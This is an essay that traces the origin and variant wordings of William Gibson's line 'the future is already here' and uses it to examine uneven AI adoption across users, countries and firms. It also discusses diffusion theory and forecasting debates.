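# "The future is already here, it's just not evenly distributed": William Gibson's line in debates about the spread of AI

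## Who said it, and what did he mean?

Most people credit "The future is already here, it's just not evenly distributed" to the novelist William Gibson. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), speakers use it to say that powerful AI already exists but most people, firms and governments have not yet encountered it. That is a claim about diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first users to the rest of a population.

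The line is decades older than the AI systems people now apply it to, and it circulates in several versions. The exact wording matters because only some versions imply that everybody eventually gets the technology.

Gibson (born 1948) is an American-Canadian science fiction writer who has lived in Vancouver since the early 1970s. He coined the word "cyberspace" in a 1982 short story and made it famous with his first novel, *Neuromancer* (1984), in which hackers plug their nervous systems into a worldwide computer network.

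### The paper trail

The oldest known printing is on page C1 of the *San Francisco Examiner* of April 19, 1992, where the words "As William Gibson put it" introduce the line, "The future has arrived - it's just not evenly distributed yet." Fred Shapiro, who edits *The Yale Book of Quotations*, posted the find to the American Dialect Society's mailing list in September 2010, just after Garson O'Toole, who writes the website Quote Investigator, began a search there. The oldest printing O'Toole had at the start was from September 1995 (O'Toole, 2010, *Modern Proverb*), and within four days the two had pushed the date back by more than three years.

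It is less clear which article carried the sentence. *A Virtual Reality Check* (Rosenberg, 1992) is the obvious candidate because it has the same date and discusses Gibson and virtual reality, a technology that the press then covered heavily but almost no one had at home. However, the copy on Rosenberg's website does not contain the line, so it may have come from something else on the page.

A year later, in 1993, the journalist Charlie Meyerson taped an interview in which Gibson says the line himself. Meyerson released the recording in 2016, and Meyerson Strategy's *Back in 1993, ‘cyberspace’ pioneer William Gibson didn’t have an email address* (2016) places the line about a minute and forty seconds in. In April 1994 Steven Spenser repeated the *Examiner*'s wording in *The Seattle Times*, in an article about jobs on the "information superhighway," and again credited Gibson. O'Toole also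 found this article.

Shapiro (2010), in *Modern Proverb*, reported that the *Courier-Mail*, apparently the Brisbane newspaper, credited the line to a Doug Kalish rather than Gibson on June 6, 1995. O'Toole had never seen the line credited to Kalish. Three months after the *Courier-Mail* piece, John Perry Barlow, the Grateful Dead lyricist who co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, used the same wording in Denver's *Rocky Mountain News* and called it a "Bill Gibson line." Since the credits to Gibson start three years before the one to Kalish, my best guess is that Kalish was quoting Gibson and the attribution was dropped before publication.

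The firmest evidence comes from Gibson's appearance on *Talk of the Nation*, a National Public Radio (NPR) call-in program, on November 30, 1999. *Talk of the Nation, 11-30-99* (Aegis, 1999), a listener's note from the same day, lists the other guests as the novelist David Brin and Ann Simon, a consultant to *The X-Files*. Just before the twelve-minute mark, Gibson begins with "As I've said many times" and says that the future is already here, "just not very evenly distributed." O'Toole confirmed the quotation by listening to the audio.

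So Gibson did say it, and by 1999 he was saying it habitually. Nobody has established when he first said it. The *Examiner*'s phrasing suggests that he had used the line before April 1992, and the quotation site WIST lists the original use as unconfirmed. According to the archive of MIFF, the Melbourne film festival, Gibson muses in Marianne Trench's 1990 documentary *Cyberpunk* that part of the world's population is already "post-human." The idea is similar, since it means that a change has reached some people and not others, but the wording is different.

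### False trails

In February 2004 the sociologist Barry Wellman wanted to quote the line in a paper on the digital divide and needed a page number. Websites wrongly gave *Neuromancer* as the source, and Wellman searched the 1984 edition without finding it.

Others pointed to *The Economist*. A blog had cited the issue of June 23, 2000, but participants in a Usenet discussion that same month, including Moloney and Henry, worked out that the magazine published no issue on that date. The issue of June 23, 2001 did contain the line, but only second-hand. One participant suspected that somebody had mistyped the year and everyone else had copied the mistake.

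In *Famous quotes from nowhere*, Hargittai (2004) asked readers of the blog Crooked Timber where the line came from, and the economist Brad DeLong replied, "I got it from Bruce Sterling." Sterling is Gibson's friend and co-author. DeLong quoted another reader's blog, which mentioned a newsgroup post that had Sterling using versions of the line as early as 1993. Even if that is right, the *Examiner* piece is earlier, and Sterling could easily have helped spread the line.

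Someone in the Usenet discussion noticed that the line was in circulation before 1999 and guessed that it came from Gibson's interview on NPR's *Fresh Air* on August 31, 1993. A website later reported this guess as fact. O'Toole could not find an archive of the program and thought that somebody might have confused two radio shows. Once the 1992 printing turned up, O'Toole noted that the *Fresh Air* lead no longer mattered for establishing the earliest date.

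### What hangs on "yet"

Martha Barnette and Grant Barrett, who host *A Way with Words*, an American radio show about language, discuss the line as a modern proverb in *The Future is Here Proverb*. Like other proverbs, it changes as people repeat it.

| Date | Where | Wording | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1992 | *San Francisco Examiner* | "has arrived - it's just not evenly distributed yet" | Shapiro, in O'Toole |
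| 1993 | Gibson, taped interview | "already here — it's just not very evenly distributed" | Meyerson Strategy |
| April 1994 | *The Seattle Times* | "has arrived - it's just not evenly distributed yet" | O'Toole |
| June 1995 | *Courier-Mail* (credits Kalish) | "already here, it's just unevenly distributed" | Shapiro |
| May 1996 | *U.S. News & World Report* | "has arrived; it's just not evenly distributed" | Moloney and Henry |
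| January 1997 | Speech by a Canadian minister | "It just hasn't been evenly distributed yet" | Moloney and Henry |
| November 1999 | Gibson, on NPR | "already here; it's just not very evenly distributed" | Moloney and Henry |
| March 2000 | Gibson, newspaper interview | "already here and it is very unevenly distributed" | Andrew Brown, in Hargittai |

A speaker who ends the line with "yet" is predicting that the uneven distribution will pass and that people who lack the technology today will get it later. Without "yet", "not very evenly distributed" is true whether the gap closes in five years or never closes. It is also a much safer claim, since hardly any technology has ever been spread evenly.

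In April 1997 the trade magazine *Digital Media* took a position in between, telling its readers that the future never gets evenly distributed but that they could count on more of it all the time. On that view, everyone can become better off even if the gap between them stays the same.

All the versions with "yet" in the table come from other people quoting Gibson, and his own recorded statements lack it. This suggests, but only weakly, that the word wasn't his. Meyerson wrote the caption for the 1993 tape in 2016, when the wording with "very" had become standard, and a caption is weak evidence of exact wording. The *Examiner*'s version is also older than any of Gibson's recorded ones. Gibson may have used "yet" at first and later dropped it, or a journalist may have added it to round off the sentence.

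### Gibson's own explanations

Gibson's comments on the idea fit better with the version without "yet." The clearest example is his interview with Andrew Brown for London's *Sunday Express* in March 2000, which Brown later quoted in a comment under Hargittai's post. Gibson told Brown that we have lost the sense of the future as something up ahead, past the windscreen. He said it is already here and "arrives in bits and pieces constantly." He concluded that science fiction in the old sense had become impossible to write, because "There is no arrival point."

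This is a problem for anyone who uses the line to say that the rest of the world will catch up. If the future keeps arriving in pieces, the first users will have moved on to something else by the time the last users get the first piece. Each technology might still reach everyone, but there would never be a time when everyone had all of them.

A later interviewer, in Scientific American's *Cities in Fact and Fiction*, asked whether Gibson had been thinking of cities. Gibson called the line "a very scalable observation" and gave examples from large to small: electric light and its absence, as seen from orbit; the infrastructure of different neighborhoods in one city; his own 1927 house, whose original wiring was being replaced; and a human skeleton with one artificial joint. None of these is a new invention. Electric light was more than a century old by then, but it still counts as "the future"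 wherever it is missing. In the last two examples, the old and the new are in the same building or body, so the unevenness has nothing to do with rich and poor places.

Gibson traces this way of seeing to childhood. When he was eight, he moved to his mother's home town in southwestern Virginia. In *Surface Tension*, an October 2010 interview, he told Turner that the move took him from the 1950s to somewhere in the 1930s, except with 1950s television. He could see an airliner, then turn around and see a man plowing a field with a mule. This gave him a sense that historical time "is not necessarily distributed evenly" and that some places are "not backward but just before."

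Gibson also told Turner that everyone lives in someone else's future and, at the same time, in someone else's past. He makes nearly the same remark in a passage from his essay collection *Distrust That Particular Flavor* (2012), reproduced in Wikiquote's *William Gibson*, and adds that when we arrive in the capital-F Future, we always find that it is the lower-case now. So "the future" in the line is a relative term, and whether a given tool belongs to it depends on the observer, although "just before" does sound as if the mule plowman is in a queue, waiting for a turn.

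When an interviewer asked Gibson to expand on the line during his tour for the novel *The Peripheral* (2014), he talked about how new technology depends on older technology, according to captions on Amara. He described waking up, poking at a tablet and seeing the sky over London in a picture a stranger had posted that very minute, which people had never been able to do before. He placed this near the top of a pyramid of older technologies, with cereal farming at the bottom, then cities, then the sewers that keep the cities from dying of cholera. He said we no longer think of the lower layers as technology, though we would be in serious trouble if one of them failed. He also told the audience to run if they ever met a science fiction writer who claimed to predict the future.

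In September 2017 the public radio program *Marketplace Tech* connected the line to money, in a series called "Evenly Distributed" about who has access to life-changing technology and who doesn't. The series opened with an interview with Gibson, *William Gibson on the collision of tech, money and access* (2017). The host, Molly Wood, spoke with him for about 40 minutes, but they spent a good part of that time on the plots of his books, according to Marketplace's *The Source Code* (2017).

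The program chose the series title, but Gibson has long been concerned with access too. In *The Man Who Named Cyberspace* (Rosenberg, 1994), he objected to readers who took *Neuromancer* for a plain dystopia, since many people live in such wretched conditions that they would find its world "a raging utopia." He also told *Scientific American* that he depicts the gulfs between rich and poor because they exist. His line covers both gaps caused by timing, which close with waiting, and gaps caused by price, which waiting may not narrow at all.

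### The sales slogan

Business writers were using the line well before anyone had identified its source. *Corporate Cashflow*, a magazine for finance managers, printed it in April 1996, *Computer Dealer News* in January 1997 and *Tooling & Production* in April 1999. In 2004, one of the Usenet participants searched a periodicals database for Gibson's name together with "future" and "distributed" and found 84 items.

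On March 8, 1999, *Forbes* described the most deliberate use of the line, reporting that the sentiment, "cribbed from science fiction writer William Gibson," was "both dogma and sales slogan at Andersen Consulting," the firm that later became Accenture. The slogan suits a consultancy because it implies that the new system already works at some other company, so buying it is not a gamble, and that a competitor may already have it. *Forbes* printed the slogan without "yet," but the sales pitch still depends on the idea that the distribution will change, because a client who thought the gap between companies was permanent would have no reason to pay a consultant to close it.

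## What is the line used to claim about AI, and are the claims true?

Writers on AI use Gibson's line to make three claims: people use little of what AI can do, some countries and firms are far ahead of others, and people in the AI industry already live in everyone else's future. All three gaps are real, but most measurements compare users with one another, so they show that a gap exists but not how much the people behind are missing.

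### People use little of what AI can do

In his January 2026 *Wall Street Journal* column, *Our AI Future Is Already Here, It's Just Not Evenly Distributed*, Christopher Mims wrote that there is a huge gap between what AI can do and what most people do with it. The headline has no "yet," but Mims predicts that the gap will close. He expects this to take years, with adoption of existing AI snowballing well into the next decade.

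One of his examples is a goatherd and software developer in rural Australia who helped discover a way to get more out of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. A small program repeatedly prompts the AI to improve the code it has already written. Users call this the Ralph Wiggum technique, after the dim but persistent boy in *The Simpsons*, and Mims reports that it can produce finished programs without human help.

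Ethan Mollick, who studies innovation at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, told Mims that this was an example of "capability overhang." The term usually means the gap between what existing AI models can do and what people use them for. Mollick uses it more narrowly, for abilities that nobody knew about until a user found them. Gibson's line fits these abilities poorly because it implies that somebody already has the future, whereas nobody had the Ralph Wiggum technique until someone thought of it.

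OpenAI applies the term to well-known abilities that most customers ignore. In *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), it tries to measure this by counting reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model generates while working through a problem before answering. Harder questions typically take more of them. To make the comparison fair, OpenAI looked only at ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who all pay $20 a month and have the same access to reasoning models.

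The heavy user in this comparison, at the 95th percentile, used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user, and almost three times as many per message. So heavy users seem to ask harder questions as well as more of them. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many as the median Plus user. Comparing an average with a median probably exaggerates the difference, since a few very heavy users can pull up an average. But OpenAI also left out Codex (its coding agent) and the other tools that its engineers and researchers mainly use, which could understate the difference.

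None of this measures how much of the models' ability goes unused, and OpenAI concedes in a footnote that its proxy doesn't capture the true ceiling. For the ceiling, it points to GDPval, its own test of 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations, on which the best models at the time matched industry experts on about 70% of tasks. But a median user might have little need for those tasks. If the heavy user is a programmer and the median user mostly wants help with emails, one would expect a sevenfold gap even if both were getting everything they needed.

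OpenAI's figures suggest that paying business users also seem to neglect ChatGPT's features less than the word "overhang" implies. Among people who used ChatGPT Enterprise in a given month, 19% had never tried data analysis, 14% had never tried reasoning and 12% had never tried search, so each feature had been tried by more than four in five users.

The technology analyst Benedict Evans blames light use on the product. He argues, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that ChatGPT hasn't changed the lives of people who open it only once or twice a week and have no use for it on most days. On this view, talk of a capability gap looks like a way to avoid admitting that the product doesn't clearly meet a need. Evans also says that at least 90% of users don't pay. OpenAI's Plus figures exclude them, so the gap across all users could be much larger than sevenfold.

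The German technology site heise similarly objected, in *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications*, that OpenAI treats heavier use of reasoning as higher productivity and doesn't mention that it would itself benefit most from more use. OpenAI does cite a survey of 9,000 workers in almost 100 enterprises, in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time. But these savings are self-reported, and people who find a tool helpful tend to use it more.

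Mims is therefore right that most people use AI far less intensively than its heaviest users do. It is still unclear whether most of them would gain much by copying the heaviest users. Evans's explanation is a serious alternative to the idea that they just haven't realized how useful AI could be to them.

### Some countries and firms are far ahead of others

Microsoft regularly estimates what share of people aged 15 to 64 use generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Its newest figures, for the second quarter of 2026, are cited here as reported by InfoQuest (2026), a Thai news agency, and ITHome (2026), a Chinese technology site. The older figures come from Microsoft's technical paper *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and from its *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) and *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026).

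| Share of working-age people using generative AI | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Gap between Global North and Global South | 9.8 points | 10.6 points | 12.1 points | 12.6 points |

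The United States leads in developing frontier models but ranks only 21st in using them, so living near the inventors evidently doesn't make people the first to use the models.

Microsoft describes the difference in AI use between the Global North and the Global South as a widening divide. The gap has widened in percentage points, but the ratio has barely changed. The North's share was 1.75 times the South's at the end of 2025 (24.7% against 14.1%) and 1.78 times in the second quarter of 2026 (28.8% against 16.2%). Use grew by about 17% in the North and 15% in the South, and similar growth rates widen the percentage-point gap when one group starts from a higher level.

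South Korea's share rose quickly, from 25.9% in mid-2025 to 40.6% a year later. Microsoft credits government policy, a craze for AI images in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, and models that got much better at Korean. On the Korean college entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. It's hard to know how much each cause mattered. But if the improvement in Korean mattered a lot, the future wasn't "already here" for Koreans in 2023, because the product English speakers were using didn't yet work well for them.

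#### What Microsoft counts

Microsoft counts someone as a user if they visited any of 19 AI tools even once during the period, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). Someone who tried ChatGPT once counts the same as someone who works with it all day, so these figures don't measure how much each person uses AI.

They are also estimates, and a good deal of modeling goes into them. Microsoft mainly observes Windows computers whose owners have agreed to share data, and it drops people with less than 90 minutes of total activity a month. Misra and colleagues then multiply three numbers:

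AI user share = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (share of people with a desktop device) × (mobile scaling factor)

When few people in a country agree to share data, as in parts of Europe, Microsoft mixes the country's own figure with the global average. If a country's rate of data sharing is half the average, Microsoft gives it a figure midway between its own and the global average. This hides some of the real variation between countries.

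The device term probably works in the opposite direction. Misra and colleagues rescale the number of computers per person so that the country with the fewest gets 0.1 and a country at the 90th percentile gets 1. They find that AI use closely tracks GDP per person, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Since people in richer countries own more computers, some of that correlation must come from the formula.

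Phone use is the largest unknown. Microsoft assumes that AI use divides between phones and computers in the same proportion as ordinary web traffic, and that people who use AI on a computer are neither more nor less likely than others to use it on a phone. Suppose 20% of people in a country use AI on computers and 30% use it on phones. Under the second assumption, 6% do both, so the total is 44%. But if everyone who uses AI on a computer also uses it on a phone, the total is 30%. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the real overlap is probably larger than they assume, but they expect this to inflate their estimate only slightly.

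Even so, the world figure may be too low. A little over five billion people are of working age, so 18.8% is about one billion people using any of the 19 tools over three months. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* of September 2026 put the weekly users of ChatGPT alone at 1.2 billion. Some of those will be children or pensioners, and some may have more than one account, but the two figures are hard to reconcile.

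Surveys give higher numbers too. Mims cites a Pew Research Center finding that 62% of Americans report using AI several times a week, more than twice Microsoft's figure for the end of 2025. One likely reason is that people answering a survey may well count AI features inside other software, which Our World in Data points out are left out of Microsoft's measure.

#### Wide access, uneven depth

ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, so simple access to AI is already broad, though far from universal. Misra and colleagues note that only 27% of people in low-income countries have reliable internet access. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* names weak electricity, skills, management and institutions as further obstacles. Some of these can stop a country from getting much out of AI even after its people are online.

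The ranking of countries also changes when it is based on depth of use. OpenAI found that Plus subscribers in leading countries use three times as many reasoning tokens per person as those in lagging countries, and that Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam have the highest averages. A $20 subscription costs a much larger share of income in Pakistan than in Singapore, so Pakistani subscribers are probably unusually keen, and their average doesn't show that the typical Pakistani is a heavier user than the typical Singaporean. The gap between countries depends on the task. Singapore sends more than three times as many coding messages per user as a typical country, but the leading countries send only 46% more messages for looking up information and making images or other media.

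The gap between firms has grown quickly. Each month OpenAI ranks its business customers by output tokens per active user, which is roughly how much text and code its models generate for each person using them. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, published in August 2026, reports that the top 10% of firms generated 8.3 times as much per active user in June as typical firms (those between the 45th and 55th percentiles), up from 2.6 times in January. An earlier OpenAI report, *How frontier firms are pulling ahead*, found a gap of 3.5 times, up from two times a year before, but it used the 95th percentile as its top group, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the later ones.

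Much of the recent jump probably comes from coding agents. By June, Codex generated 64% of the output tokens that enterprise customers got from Codex and ChatGPT combined. An agent working through a long task generates far more text than a chatbot answering a question, so a firm can rise sharply in the ranking by giving its programmers Codex. OpenAI also redoes the ranking every month, so the leaders in June may not be the same firms as in January. The ranking includes only OpenAI customers, so it leaves out firms that have never bought any AI, which are presumably the ones people quoting Gibson have in mind.

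It isn't clear that the leaders are ahead in anything besides use. Fortune (2026) noticed a table in OpenAI's research that shows no significant relationship between a firm's revenue per employee and how much its employees use AI. This is weak evidence that AI doesn't benefit firms, because the revenue figures date from before those employees began using ChatGPT. At most, the table suggests that firms with high revenue per employee didn't go on to become especially heavy users. But these data also don't show that heavy use makes firms richer.

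### Insiders already live in the future

Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, made the most personal version of the argument in February 2026. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) told friends and family outside the industry that he was no longer needed for the technical work of his job. He said he would describe an app in plain English, leave his computer for four hours and come back to find it finished. The AI wrote tens of thousands of lines of code, opened the app, clicked through the buttons and fixed problems before asking him to test it. A couple of months earlier, he had still been correcting the AI as it worked.

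From this he argued that lawyers, accountants, doctors and others who work on screens would soon go through what programmers just had. He cited estimates of one to five years from people building the systems. He thought most people couldn't see it coming because they used free versions of AI tools, which he said were more than a year behind the paid ones. He ended by reworking Gibson's line as "The future is already here. It just hasn't knocked on your door yet," followed by "It's about to."

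This is credible as a report on his own work, and others in the industry describe something similar. OpenAI says its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor in mid-August 2026, although people still set the priorities and judged the results.

The inference from programming to everything else is weaker. An AI can run an app and see whether the buttons work, but it can't test a legal contract that way, since a bad clause may do no harm until a dispute years later. Shumer's evidence on law comes mostly from the managing partner of one large firm, who told him that AI was like having a team of associates on call. Shumer grants that licensing, liability and regulation will slow adoption in some fields, but he thinks they will only delay it.

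*Fortune*, which had run a shortened version of the essay, published a reply nine days later. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing*, accept that AI can do long and complex tasks at record speed. They object that Shumer says a remarkably small number of people are shaping the future, yet describes building whole apps from a few sentences, which anyone could write. They think AI may be "the greatest democratizing event of all time," and worry that Shumer's comparison of it to Covid will frighten legislators into restricting it.

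These claims are largely compatible, since a few companies can decide which models exist while millions of people decide what to do with them. Chilson and Frazier are right that the tools are cheap and open to nearly everyone, but Shumer never denied it. He advised people to buy a $20 subscription and practice for an hour a day, and complained that they don't. Chilson and Frazier also say little about his central prediction, that other professions will go the way of programming within a few years.

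#### Skill and access

Shumer is an insider in the sense that he is good at using models that anyone can buy. A reader who doubts him can pay $20 to check his claims, and with enough practice can become the same kind of insider.

Employees of frontier labs can also use models their companies have not released, an advantage that outsiders cannot make up for with practice. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. So the model solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them with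 very little human guidance.

A mathematician outside OpenAI could not have gotten those results that day by writing better prompts, because the model wasn't for sale. Gibson's line is literally true here, more so than in Shumer's essay. It is also harder to act on, because people without access can't get it by improving their skills. They have to wait for a release, and companies sometimes hold models back.

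The British blogger Russell Davies (2008) mocked people who quote Gibson's line. He had seen a couple of disappointing futurologists do it and admitted that he had done it too. He suggested saying instead that the future is everywhere, but if someone is quoting this line, "it's probably not where you are." Scott Smith replied in the comments that the line's point was still valid, and Davies apologized for being flippant. Smith then added that a lot of the future had been in the room at LIFT, a recent technology conference.

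The joke is still partly fair as a criticism of Shumer. His phrase "your door" implies that the future has reached him but not yet his readers. But by his own account, he is building on foundations that other people laid and has almost no influence over what comes next. Like his readers, he also has no access to internal models.

It works less well against people at the labs, who do know things their audience doesn't. That knowledge may not make them better forecasters, and they have an interest in making their products sound important. Still, an OpenAI researcher who told a room of mathematicians in early October 2026 that the future was already here would have been right, though the mathematicians could not have checked until the manuscripts came out.

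## Can the future be forecast from the people who already have it?

The claim that some people already have the future describes the present. Most people who quote Gibson's line also use it to forecast that everyone will later do what early users do now. Shumer makes this kind of forecast when he expects lawyers to go through what programmers just went through, and so do speakers who add "yet" to the line.

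Forecasting the future from early users requires four assumptions. First, the new habit has to spread, which isn't guaranteed, because some early users are hobbyists whom nobody follows. Second, later users have to resemble the early ones, or at least want the same thing. Third, the forecaster has to know roughly how long later users will take to adopt it. Fourth, the technology can't change much in the meantime, or later users will end up with something different.

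The last of these did not hold for electric power in factories. Qi (2026) recounts in *The AI Era Is Here. But Will It Reach Everyone?* that most factory owners in the 1890s simply replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. Their machines still stood in a line along one overhead shaft. Productivity rose sharply only decades later, when factories rearranged their floors so that work could happen in parallel. A visitor to the most modern factory of 1895 could have predicted that other factories would get electricity, but would have missed the change in layout that made it so valuable.

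### Late or never?

Even when a technology is clearly spreading, it is hard to tell early on whether the people behind are late or will never catch up. Diffusion often follows an S-shaped curve, with slow early adoption, then rapid growth and finally mass use, according to WIPO's *How Do Technologies Diffuse?* (WIPO is the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency). The logistic equation is a common way to draw such a curve:

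share = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

Here t is the time in years, t0 is the moment when half the group uses the technology, and k sets the speed of adoption. In an invented example, k is 0.8 a year, a leading country is at 60% and a following country is at 20%. Rearranging the equation gives k(t − t0) = ln(share / (1 − share)), which is 0.41 for the leader and −1.39 for the follower. Dividing the difference, 1.79, by 0.8 gives an adoption lag of 2.24 years.

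But a follower that started at the same time as the leader and moves just as fast could also be at about 20% if its ceiling, the share of people who will ever use the technology, is only 40% of the leader's.

| Leader | Follower that is 2.24 years late | Gap | Follower with 40% of the leader's ceiling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 8 points | 4% | 6 points |
| 60% | 20% | 40 points | 24% | 36 points |
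| 95% | 76% | 19 points | 38% | 57 points |

The rows are a little over three years apart. When the leader is at 60%, the two followers are only four points apart, and a researcher could easily mistake one for the other in a survey. Three years later, one has nearly caught up and the other has almost stopped growing. Both fall further behind the leader at first, so a widening gap doesn't show that a follower will stay behind.

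A second survey helps tell the two followers apart. One year after the leader reaches 60%, the late follower is at 36% and the one with the low ceiling is at 31%. A year later, they are at 55% and 35%. But this works neatly only because the example fixes the curve's shape in advance, and nobody knows that shape for a real technology.

Microsoft's estimates of AI use can't yet show whether the Global South is following the same logistic curve as the Global North, only later, or has a proportionally lower ceiling. Given how much use grew in the North between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, use in the South should have reached about 16.8% in the first case and about 16.4% in the second. Microsoft's figure is 16.2%, but its estimates are far too rough for a difference of half a point to be meaningful.

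### What happened with older technologies

Poor countries now get new technologies much sooner than they used to, but they still use them less than rich countries do. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) covers 31 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. Adoption lags fell from 50 years in the period before 1950 to 15 years in the period after 2000, yet developing economies use the technologies only 53% as intensively as advanced economies do.

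These lags run from a technology's invention to its first use in a country, which is a much lower threshold than use by, say, 20% of the population. Qi reports that, on this measure, ships took 120 years to spread around the world and generative AI took four days. The four-day figure means only that somebody in the average country was using generative AI within days. It doesn't show when most people there will use it, or how much.

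The distinction has mattered a lot for incomes. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, found that adoption lags between rich and poor countries converged over the last two centuries while intensity of use diverged. Lags explain a significant part of the growing income gap in the 19th century, when poor countries often waited a very long time for new technologies. The divergence in intensity explains the gap's growth in the 20th century. In the working-paper version, they attributed 80% of the divergence in incomes since 1820 to the two patterns together. A forecaster in 1900 who looked only at how quickly inventions were arriving in poor countries would have expected incomes to converge, but they diverged.

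Fink and colleagues see the first signs of convergence in intensity of use for technologies from after 2000, and mobile phones have even reversed the old pattern. After controlling for adoption lags, WIPO's *How Intensively Are New Technologies Used?* finds that non-advanced economies use 2G at 110% of the advanced level, 3G at 98% and 4G at 135%, partly because people there skipped landlines.

Kenyans also used their phones for M-PESA, which sends money by text message. A forecast of Kenyan phone use based on early users in rich countries would probably have been too low and left out one of the main reasons for that use. AI reaches many people through the same phones, so it may well follow the newer pattern, though that pattern is only about 25 years old.

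### Virtual reality and the baby boom

Virtual reality's early users were easy to find. On April 19, 1992, the day of the line's oldest known printing, Rosenberg reported that visitors to UC Berkeley's student center could try it for a dollar a minute, playing capture the flag among pterodactyls. In Japan, department-store customers could walk around a virtual kitchen before paying for the real one. Jaron Lanier, who coined the term "virtual reality," thought movie-quality graphics were 20 years away.

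Rosenberg bet that thrill rides would outsell the creative uses Lanier hoped for, if the technology ever became cheap enough. He was right, since people today buy headsets mostly for games. But headsets didn't sell in large numbers until the mid-2010s, and most households still don't own one. Someone who watched the students in Berkeley could have guessed what people would do with virtual reality, but not when or how many would do it. More than thirty years later, it is still unclear whether people without headsets will eventually buy them or just aren't interested.

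The management writer Peter Drucker had a phrase similar to Gibson's, "the future that has already happened." He was using it by 1964, in *Managing for Results*, according to Claremont Graduate University (2025). Drucker thought predicting events was futile. In O'Reilly's *The Daily Drucker*, he recommends exploiting "the time lag between the appearance of a discontinuity" and its full impact.

Births are the clearest example. Process Excellence Network's *How to Predict the Next "Big Thing"* applies Drucker's method to the American baby boom that began in 1946. Anyone could count the babies, who would be teenagers about fifteen years later regardless of anyone's decisions. Deaths and migration would change their number only a little, so a school board or a toy company could plan years ahead.

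Early AI users are a less reliable guide than births, because they don't turn into later users the way babies turn into teenagers, and the delay between early and later use isn't known. Drucker's own list also includes changes in knowledge, culture and industry, whose effects follow after much less regular delays than those of births, so his phrase can be applied as loosely as Gibson's. A finished model that a frontier lab hasn't released is more like a birth, because it exists and the lab will probably sell it or a successor. But the lab chooses the release date, and customers still have to find a use for the model.

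### Are institutions slow, or is AI not good enough?

Estimating the lag for AI requires knowing what is holding people back. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mostly blame the slowness of people and institutions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They argue that the invention of AI methods, the development of products and the adoption of those products each have their own speed limit. A better model, for example, doesn't change the liability rules that can slow its adoption in a hospital.

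Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernizing are obvious. They expect slow effects even if AI capabilities keep improving rapidly, so they say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. That is consistent, but it means benchmark scores can hardly test the theory.

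They also insist that having access to a tool is different from using it. Almost a year after "thinking" models arrived in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. This fits their view that products matter as well as models. But it also means that some of what looked like people being slow to change was the result of a menu that most of them ignored, which OpenAI got around with a single release.

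The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks this explanation is "cope." In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argues that companies outside programming get little value from AI because the models can't do enough of the work. Borrowing a comparison from the researcher Steven Byrnes, he says that skilled, enterprising immigrants fit into a new economy at once, and human-level AI could do the same. Such AI should be even easier to bring in than a person, since it could read a company's messages and files in minutes. Hiring a person is also risky, whereas a company could start another copy of a model it had already vetted.

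Patel thinks the main ability AI models lack is learning on the job. A biologist he met at dinner had recently been examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel objects that it isn't worth building a training process for the way one lab prepares its slides, then another for the next small task. A human learns hundreds of such tasks from experience and a few corrections.

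The comparison with immigrants is weaker than it looks. Immigrants step into jobs that employers designed for humans, with a manager and somebody to hold responsible when things go wrong. Even so, experienced doctors and lawyers who move abroad often can't practice until they have passed new exams. Institutions do hold back capable workers, in the same professions where Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to hold back AI.

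The disagreement affects any forecast based on early users. If Patel is right, the lag could collapse once models learn on the job, so its current length is a poor guide to the future. Adoption of even an excellent model will have to wait for firms, regulators and courts if Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

#### Evidence that could separate them

Both sides expect people to use today's AI lightly, so light use doesn't show which side is right. Cases where only the firm or only the model changes are more useful. If a firm gets much more out of the same models after training its staff or reorganizing, the firm was the obstacle. If use jumps when a better model comes out, in firms that have changed nothing else, then the old model was the obstacle.

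According to Qi, Google found in 2025 that only one in three British workers used AI on the job, and that daily use doubled after simple training. The training didn't make the models any better, so this is some evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor. But an obstacle that simple training can remove is unlikely to delay AI for decades. South Korea's rise in AI use may support Patel, since models had become much better at Korean, but that wasn't the only cause.

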